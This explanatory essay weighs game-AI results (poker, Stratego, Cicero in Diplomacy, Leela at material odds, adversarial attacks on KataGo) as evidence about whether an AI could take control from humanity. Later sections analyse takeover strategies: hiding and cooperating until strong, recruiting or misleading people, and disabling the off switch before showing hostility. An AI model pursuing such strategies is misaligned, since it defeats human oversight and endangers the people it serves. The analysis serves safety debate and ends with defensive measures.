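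Pluribus extended the result to six players, where even a perfectly balanced strategy can lose. It played 10,000 hands against groups of five drawn from 13 professionals and won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. Training it cost less than $150 in computing. Darren Elias, one of the professionals, thought its main strength was randomising consistently, which most people cannot do.

In Stratego, a board game, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns what an enemy piece is only when it fights one of their own. The pieces have more than 10³³ possible arrangements, while a poker player can hold 1,326 different hands. Expensive industrial research had failed to produce a Stratego program that could beat the best human players. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that did, Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand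 dollars to train. It beat Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. It then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

Ataraxos uses a neural network to estimate which hidden pieces are likely, given how the opponent has moved. It draws many possible arrangements from this network, plays its candidate moves forward in each, and favours the moves that do well across them. The program did not adapt to Niemeijer during the three-week match, although he could study its style.

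In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Straka, Lisý and Schmid reported a similar result in a real-time strategy game with hidden information. Their program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

An AI can dominate a game with hidden information, but the result of any single game is less certain. In the Elo formula, Niemeijer's 15 percent score corresponds to a gap of about 300 points, compared with a gap of roughly 800 between Carlsen's best rating and Stockfish's. Sokota and colleagues explain that strong Stratego players have to take risks and randomise, so good players beat the best ones more often than in chess.

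Poker shows this more clearly. The results in *DeepStack* (2017), which describes another program that beat professionals, imply that luck typically moves a player's winnings by about 24 big blinds on each hand. A player with Libratus's advantage of 0.147 big blinds a hand would be ahead only about 52 percent of the time after 100 hands, 73 percent after 10,000, and 98 percent after 120,000. A takeover attempt would be closer to a short match than to 120,000 hands, so an AI that was certain to win in the long run could still lose. But the AI could wait for much better odds than average, whereas a poker player who waits loses money in forced bets.

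### Hidden intentions

Seven players in the board game Diplomacy negotiate in private and then all move at once, so each has to guess who will keep a promise. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an online league against opponents who did not know it was a machine. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero's average score was 25.8 percent, against 12.4 percent for its 82 opponents, and that it ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game.

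Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, could not learn to cooperate with people just by playing itself. An earlier program trained that way was superhuman at a two-player version of the game but did badly in games with several people, because it had learned habits that human allies did not expect. Meta's researchers therefore trained Cicero on records of human games, including nearly 13 million messages, and penalised it for straying too far from human play.

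*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Cicero won by talking. In 24 games with people who knew that a program was playing, copies of Cicero won 20. They filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. People were better at persuasion. A move suggested by one person to another changed the other's plan 21 percent of the time, while Cicero's suggestions to people did so 11 percent of the time. In games among copies of Cicero, being able to exchange messages made almost no difference to the result.

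Cicero's advantage was therefore in tactics, and its skill with allies was modest. But its language model was tiny by today's standards, and later models have been more persuasive than ordinary people in experiments. The more lasting lesson is that an AI that needs human allies has to learn from records of how people behave, which are plentiful for ordinary conversation but scarce for something like a coup.

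### Unknown rules

Poker and Stratego players know the rules even when they cannot see their opponents' cards or pieces. The Scientific American opinion piece *Why Henry Kissinger--or Anyone Else--Shouldn't Fear AI* argues that much of business is like chess played with one set of rules in Chicago on Tuesdays and another in Moscow on Thursdays, so success in games does not carry over. A defender of the chess analogy can reply that a strong mind would work out the rules by watching.

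Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that a strong mind can learn a great deal from little information. In a world where the average person is very clever and Einsteins are common, the stars begin to flicker, one each second. The flickers encode a picture of about 4 million bits (yes-or-no signals). A second picture arrives ten years later. From the first, scientists guess that they are seeing a flat image of objects in five-dimensional space. The second shows the objects moving, and the third shows how their motion changes, which is enough for the scientists to correct their laws of physics. The next few pictures contain few surprises.

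The senders turn out to be slow, rather dim beings running humanity's universe on a computer. People hide how clever they are, get onto the aliens' internet and trick an alien into mixing chemicals that build tiny machines. This takes half a billion years in humanity's time but only three days in the aliens', and the aliens never suspect anything.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information he could have drawn from his senses. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

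He accepts that there are limits. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Ten bits can therefore pick out one of 1,024 equally likely theories, and a picture of 4 million bits could in principle pick one out of vastly more. But repeated information adds nothing, and a bit gives no information about a quantity that does not affect it.

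The pseudonymous critic titotal, a computational physicist, replied in 2023 that a few frames of a falling apple fit a great many laws. For example, everything might accelerate downwards at a constant 9.8 metres per second squared, or the Earth's pull might grow stronger as the apple nears the Earth's centre, as in Newton's theory. If a webcam takes 30 frames a second and the apple starts to fall at the first frame, both theories predict that it will have dropped 0.54 centimetres by the second frame and 2.18 by the third. By then the predictions differ by about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, which is a quarter of the width of an atom and a 20-millionth of the width of a pixel that covers half a millimetre.

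The frames would therefore be identical under both theories, so by Yudkowsky's own rule even a superintelligence could not learn from them which is true. It could still prefer the simpler theory, but that theory is wrong.

titotal adds that the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, with no gravity at all. A second apple would make things worse, since the two would fall side by side without visibly moving towards each other, which looks like evidence that masses do not attract. In fact they do, but two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other billions of times more weakly than a gentle breeze pushes on them. Henry Cavendish measured such a force in the 1790s only by using a ball of about 160 kilograms and a very sensitive balance, shut away from draughts.

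Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity, and a mind that had explored enough mathematics might well do so. But it would need to know that the theory was true to build anything that depends on it.

A real AI would start with far more than three frames, as titotal accepts, because it could read everything people have published. Yudkowsky's story also depends on reading published work. Its humans have not fully worked out the aliens' physics when they get online, and they figure out the rest by reading the aliens' papers, learning more from them than the aliens did. So the rules that would hold back a real AI are those nobody has measured, such as how a new molecule behaves in the human body.

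### No simulator

All the specialist game programs trained in simulators. Ataraxos's simulator handles millions of moves a second, and after each practice game the program can see the pieces that were hidden and correct its guesses. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which people can build a fast, accurate simulator.

General language models, which have read about poker but have not had this kind of practice, do worse. *PokerSkill*, a May 2026 paper, tested several against a specialist poker program. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands, the same as a simple program that followed a written guide and used no language model. With the guide, GPT-5.5 still lost 5.7.

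Outside games and software, practice is slow, and a failed attempt changes the conditions for the next one. Simulations can also leave out important things. Mind Matters' *Why AI Chess Champs Are Not Taking Over the World* quotes a 2018 Quanta Magazine article about robot arms that needed practice with real bottles even to screw on a cap, because their simulators did not capture the details of contact between surfaces.

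A clever planner can learn more from each experiment. Suppose that one of 1,000 chemicals has the effect it wants, that each test takes a month, and that a test can cover a mixture. Testing one chemical at a time would take about 500 months on average, while testing half of the remaining chemicals each time would take ten. A planner with ten laboratories could finish in one month by writing each chemical's number as ten binary digits and having each laboratory test all the chemicals that have a 1 in a particular place. Together, the ten results would give the right chemical's number. Better planning and more laboratories would cut the time from decades to a month, but neither would make the test itself faster.

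Current AI systems already have some skill at choosing experiments. When picking machine-learning experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power more efficiently than experts did. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of space probes. Launches are so expensive that engineers fit probes with general-purpose instruments, so that they can test new ideas from Earth after the launch.

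A planner can also replace some experiments with calculation. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, an answer to a common question about AI safety, notes that an approximate simulation is often good enough, and that people usually learn much less from an experiment than they could. For software, the simulation can be almost perfect, because an attacker can install the same programs as the target and practise on them.

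Sometimes others have already done the necessary experiments. Biologists spent about fifty years measuring the shapes of proteins, one at a time, and put more than 100,000 of them in a public archive. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on this archive to predict the shapes of other proteins. *Contra EY* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky recalls critics who had doubted that even a superintelligence could do this without planet-sized computers. AlphaFold showed that those critics were wrong, and it was not superintelligent. But it succeeded because the data existed and because a protein's shape depends mainly on its own sequence, whereas a drug's effect on a patient depends on the whole body.

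Medicine lacks such data, so drugs have to be tested in people. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators authorised it in December, after a trial with about 30,000 volunteers. Most of the year went on making the vaccine, giving it to people and waiting for enough of them to catch the virus. Twice as many volunteers would have roughly halved the wait for infections, but each would still have had to wait four weeks between doses. rfarell (2025) argues in *The Structure of Opacity* that even someone who knew every molecular rule would often have to run the trial, because a drug's effect is the long-run behaviour of the whole body. Better models could save years by making more drugs succeed on the first trial, but they wouldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

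### A plan that must work the first time

Experiments could also expose an AI that is trying to stay hidden, because it would have to order materials, pay people and explain strange results. It would want to test its plans in the open as little as possible.

A plan's chance of success depends on how many of its steps the AI cannot rehearse. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and that a rehearsed step works 99 percent of the time and an unrehearsed one 70 percent. If the AI can rehearse every step, the plan works 90 percent of the time. With two unrehearsed steps the figure falls to 45 percent, and with five to 16 percent. Steps that depend on how governments react would be the hardest to rehearse.

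People have made untested devices work the first time. In 1945 the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing one first. Its designers trusted it because the mechanism was simple and they had spent years measuring how uranium behaves. They did not trust the more complicated plutonium bomb, so they tested one in the desert three weeks before Hiroshima. A superintelligence could presumably be confident in more designs without testing them, but it would also need the measurements.

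The shortage of information therefore counts most against the fastest scenarios, in which a newly built AI with an internet connection invents an unfamiliar weapon and uses it within days. It counts much less against scenarios in which people have already put an AI in charge of laboratories and factories. That AI could run its experiments openly as part of its job, and the people paying for them might see nothing unusual in the results.

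## How much extra material makes up for weaker play

A newly built AI that tried to take control would be short of resources as well as information, because people own nearly all the computers, factories and weapons. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. He saw little point in working through the details of such a fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". But chess players normally start with the same pieces, while humanity would start with more resources than the AI. Chess games played at material odds have a similar imbalance, because the stronger player starts with fewer pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal used such games to find out how many extra pieces an amateur needs to beat the strongest engine.

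### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal put his own rating at about 1100. He removed pieces from Stockfish's side of the board and played it on the chess site Lichess at the highest level the site offers. The table counts material in the usual way, with a full set of pieces worth 39 points without the king.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's material against Stockfish's | Result for titotal |
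|---|---|---|
| Queen | 39 to 30 | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | 2 wins in 4 games |
| Rook | 39 to 34 | 1 win in about 50 games |
| Knight | 39 to 36 | Lost every game |

These samples are small. Two wins in four games are consistent with a win rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent, and nine wins in ten with anything above about 56 percent. Still, by the Elo formula, he would score only about one point in 1.3 million games without a handicap. He estimated that the extra rook made him play like someone rated about 2750, and that the extra queen made him stronger than Stockfish.

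With the extra queen, he protected his pieces, avoided clever attacks and traded whenever he could. Even trades preserved his nine-point lead while reducing the total material, so his relative advantage grew. He began with 30 percent more material than the engine. Once both sides had lost their bishops and knights, he had 27 points to 18, or 50 percent more. Trades also left the engine with fewer pieces to set traps with. Stockfish still trapped him many times, winning pawns and sometimes whole pieces, but it never won back enough material before most of the pieces were gone.

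A rook is worth nearly as much as two bishops by the standard point values, but it starts in the corner behind its own pawns and usually matters only late in the game. In the opening, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms. By the time his extra rook could move freely, the engine had usually won back most of his material advantage. In one game he had a rook against a knight and an extra pawn. He saw that one natural rook move would lose the rook to a knight, so he moved it to another square and lost it to a bishop.

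Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on chess engines for many years, pointed out that a handicap is worth more to a better player. By his estimate, an extra knight makes up for a gap of about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, 600 when the weaker player is rated 1800, 400 at 1400, 200 at 900, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. Weak players lose pieces by accident so often that one extra knight soon stops mattering. As a child, titotal used to lose to his father even with an extra queen, but he now beats Stockfish with the same advantage.

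Kaufman's rule matters for the comparison with AI because it relates the value of resources to the skill of the people who hold them. Armies and power stations would be worth less to governments that did not understand what the AI was doing, or did not know that a conflict had begun.

### Engines that expect mistakes

Readers of titotal's post objected that Stockfish was the wrong engine for the test, because it does not take into account that its opponent is weak. It assumes that the other side will find the best reply. Suppose it is a queen down and must choose between two moves. A quiet move leaves it 8 points behind. A trap leaves it 10 points behind if the opponent sees it and level otherwise. The engine rates the moves at −8 and −10 and plays the quiet one. If it assigned a 60 percent chance to this opponent missing the trap, it would rate the trap at 0.4 × −10, or −4, and play it instead.

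One reader suggested using the huge records of online chess to build an engine that modelled the mistakes people make at each level. Volunteers working with the rival engine Leela later did something close to that. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that they trained Leela's network further on games in which it started a knight down against a program that imitated strong human players.

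Two matches show how much the training helped. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara played a version of Leela that lacked this training and started each game a knight down. In the blitz games (three minutes per player plus two seconds per move), he won four, drew one and lost one. In December Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, played the retrained version at the same handicap and speed. He won none, drew four and lost six, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

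Leela's search also had to change. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) measured how Leela's win rate against a fixed opponent at queen odds changed as Leela examined more positions before each move.

| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, searching longer eventually made Leela play worse. A longer search was more likely to find the refutation of each trap Leela could set, and Leela then chose its moves as if the opponent would find it too. Joshi's method fixes the probability of each opponent reply after only a brief search. Suppose the search has spent 30 of its first 50 looks on a natural capture and 5 on the quiet move that refutes the trap. From then on, it gives the capture a 60 percent chance and the refutation a 10 percent chance, however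 badly the capture turns out for the opponent. Leela can therefore search its own moves for longer without treating the opponent as stronger. Joshi reports that the change added about 150 rating points against people online.

The table gives results against strong players. Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers, reported the scores for knight and queen odds in the forum discussion *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). The results for rook odds come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

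| Leela starts without | Time for each human player | Opponents | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | 8.5 points to 0.5 in nine games |
| Knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Joel Benjamin, rated 2473 | 1, 5, 2 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39, 11, 9 |
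| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Players rated 1900 to 2463 | 18, 8, 5 |
| Queen | 1 minute | Lichess players rated over 3000 at that speed | 338, 50, 58 |

Organisers in Jerusalem paid prize money for wins and draws, so the players had a reason to try hard. Nobody beat Leela at rook odds with less than 97 percent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 92 percent. Leela kept the positions so complicated that a player who was winning would eventually overlook something. A player with an extra queen can afford such a slip, but a player with an extra rook is then left with only a small lead over one of the best players in the world, as a forum post in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* explains. Kaufman now values a knight at about 3 points at the start of a game and a rook at about 4, which fits titotal's trouble in using his rook.

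In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 games with a queen against Leela's knight. Most grandmasters who tried fell far short. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, succeeded, winning 20 points to 14 after finishing the first day behind. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average.

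The humans did much better when they had more time to think. Caruana scored half a point in nine fast games at knight odds, while Benjamin, a much lower-rated player, won his match with an hour for each game. Kaufman estimates that players facing Leela at rook odds perform about 600 rating points better in long games than in blitz. He thinks a fair match against Leela in long games needs an opponent rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds.

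The bots' online results probably overstate their strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games on Lichess, suggests that people who start winning stop playing or choose a harder handicap, and that many copy the bot's quick pace. One reader added that people resign early because a rematch is always available.

Even so, Leela's results change the lesson of titotal's experiment. If he wins 90 percent of his games against Stockfish at queen odds, a player rated about 700 would break even. Against Leela at the same odds in blitz, Kaufman puts the break-even point near international master level, about 2400. Blitz favours the machine, so slower games would narrow the difference, but the rules and the missing piece are the same in both cases. The material needed to make up for weaker play therefore depends on how well the stronger side exploits the weaker side's mistakes, and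 the first estimate was much too favourable to the humans.

titotal's general claim, that some handicap is always too large, still holds. One reader of the Leela analysis, who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess in their life, beat the bot when it started without both bishops and both knights. It took about nine attempts, and the reader won by trading pieces until Leela had few moves left to choose from.

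An AI might exploit people even better than Leela does. Leela learned from a model of human players in general, and according to the analysis, it could also study its opponent's past games. But the volunteers could teach Leela about human mistakes only because people had already recorded millions of chess games, and there are far fewer records of attempted takeovers.

### Blind spots in superhuman programs

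Strong engines also have weaknesses that ordinary players can see. For example, Stockfish misjudges fortresses, which are blocked positions that should be draws but that it scores as wins for the side with extra pieces. Leela does no better on them, according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*. The essayist and a friend once worked out that a line in a puzzle led to a fortress after ten moves. The engine scored it as a draw only when they stepped through its own suggested moves.

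Stockfish's developers could probably fix this, but fortresses are so rare that code to recognise them has not been worth the added complexity, and it might make the engine slightly weaker overall. The flaw has little effect on Stockfish's results because its opponents seldom manage to reach a fortress when they need one.

KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human, but opponents found a weakness that they could reach in almost every game. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat it, and reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* in 2023 that these programs won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacking programs are poor at Go in general, and amateurs beat them.

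In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it until it touches no empty points. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group, so that KataGo's own stones form a closed ring, and then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the method and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a bot running KataGo.

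KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Pelrine, Gleave and colleagues tested that repair and two others. For the second, they repeatedly trained a new attacker and then trained the program to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they used a program with a different type of neural network. The repairs stopped many of the known attacks, but new attackers still beat the three programs in 91, 81 and 78 percent of games, mostly with variations on the ring.

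These results support the critics of the chess analogy more directly than queen odds do. KataGo lost with equal material to opponents that were worse at the game, so being much stronger on average does not guarantee a win against someone who has found the right weakness. Defenders of the analogy can fairly reply that the researchers found the attack by playing a very large number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo, which could neither notice that it kept losing in the same way nor change its play. An AI attempting a takeover would be unlikely to give its opponents that many chances. Patient players have also found openings that work against Leela, as in *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, but they too could keep trying after each loss.

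The company that built an AI would be better able than the public to find its weaknesses. If it kept a copy, it could test the copy for them before any conflict, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. But an AI could also look for weaknesses in people, whose minds change far more slowly than software and who have no developers to retrain them.

### Who holds the pieces

titotal concluded that intelligence counts for a lot but does not make victory certain. An AI that people caught early would face the combined militaries of the world while still depending on humans for its electricity and servers, and it is hard, he wrote, to outthink a missile heading for the building that houses it. He also thought that a less intelligent AI under human control might defeat a much more intelligent rogue one. Barak and Edelman make a similar point on Windows on Theory, Barak's blog, when they argue that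 people will have AI tools of their own.

He acknowledged that his experiment did not show what would count as an extra queen in a real conflict. A numerical advantage would have to be far larger than 30 percent to match one, since generals have often beaten much larger armies. He also accepted that secrets, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side.

Many replies to titotal were about the words "caught early". One reader wrote that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence, and that a hostile AI would not reveal itself when it was weakest. Another argued that an AI with few resources would, like a sensible person in its place, hide, cooperate and make allies until it no longer needed to fight. On this view, armies would decide the outcome only if the AI had already made a mistake that a human would avoid. Developers who discover its aims in the laboratory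 can switch it off without an army, and an army may not help once the AI has spread widely.

A third reader thought this left out a likely middle stage, in which the AI deals with millions of people but cannot copy itself out of the company's computers. It could talk to possible allies, but the company could still stop it with one instruction. Humans' resources would matter most at this stage, and titotal's comparison fits it better than it fits an open war.

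In Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), Miles made a related point about Go. He said he would be sure to lose to a program like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go player, but only on the board, because people can still turn such a program off or change its goal. When a system acts in the whole world, he argued, those actions become the "equivalent of a Go move", which it can plan for. The off switch is among the strongest pieces people have, and an AI that understood its situation would try to make it useless before showing any hostility.

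Chess pieces cannot change sides, but an AI could recruit people by paying them, misleading them or offering them something they wanted. Many of humanity's resources are people, or machines that people operate, so each recruit would strengthen the AI's side and weaken humanity's. If a rook, worth five points, defected from a side with 39 points to a side with 30, the score would become 34 to 35. Defections could also hurt the AI, since employees or rival AI systems could expose a plan that needed their help.

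An AI also doesn't have to start while it is behind. Suppose it controls a thousandth of the resources its opponents do and doubles that fraction every six months through ordinary business. It would draw level after ten doublings, or five years. A chess player giving queen odds must start the game a queen down, but an AI could spend those years appearing useful. Waiting would be risky, though, because its developers might retrain or replace it, other laboratories might build something stronger, and people might learn to detect such plans.

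Another reader pointed out that designers of computer strategy games often give the computer player extra resources at the hardest levels, and experienced people beat it anyway. This is good evidence that skill can overcome a large material advantage, but these computer players usually follow simple rules and waste what they have, so Kaufman's point applies to them as well. People defending themselves against an AI would adapt, as titotal did when he gave up his usual style and started trading pieces.

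His method has a rough equivalent outside chess. A side with more resources and less skill does best when the contest is simple and slow, which is why Leela avoids trades and why its human opponents do much better with an hour than with three minutes. Governments and companies could simplify a conflict by keeping weapons and power stations off shared networks, limiting what any one AI system can control, and requiring people to approve large purchases and transfers. These measures would cost money and slow work down every day, even when no AI was planning anything, and a company that skipped them would have an advantage over its rivals.
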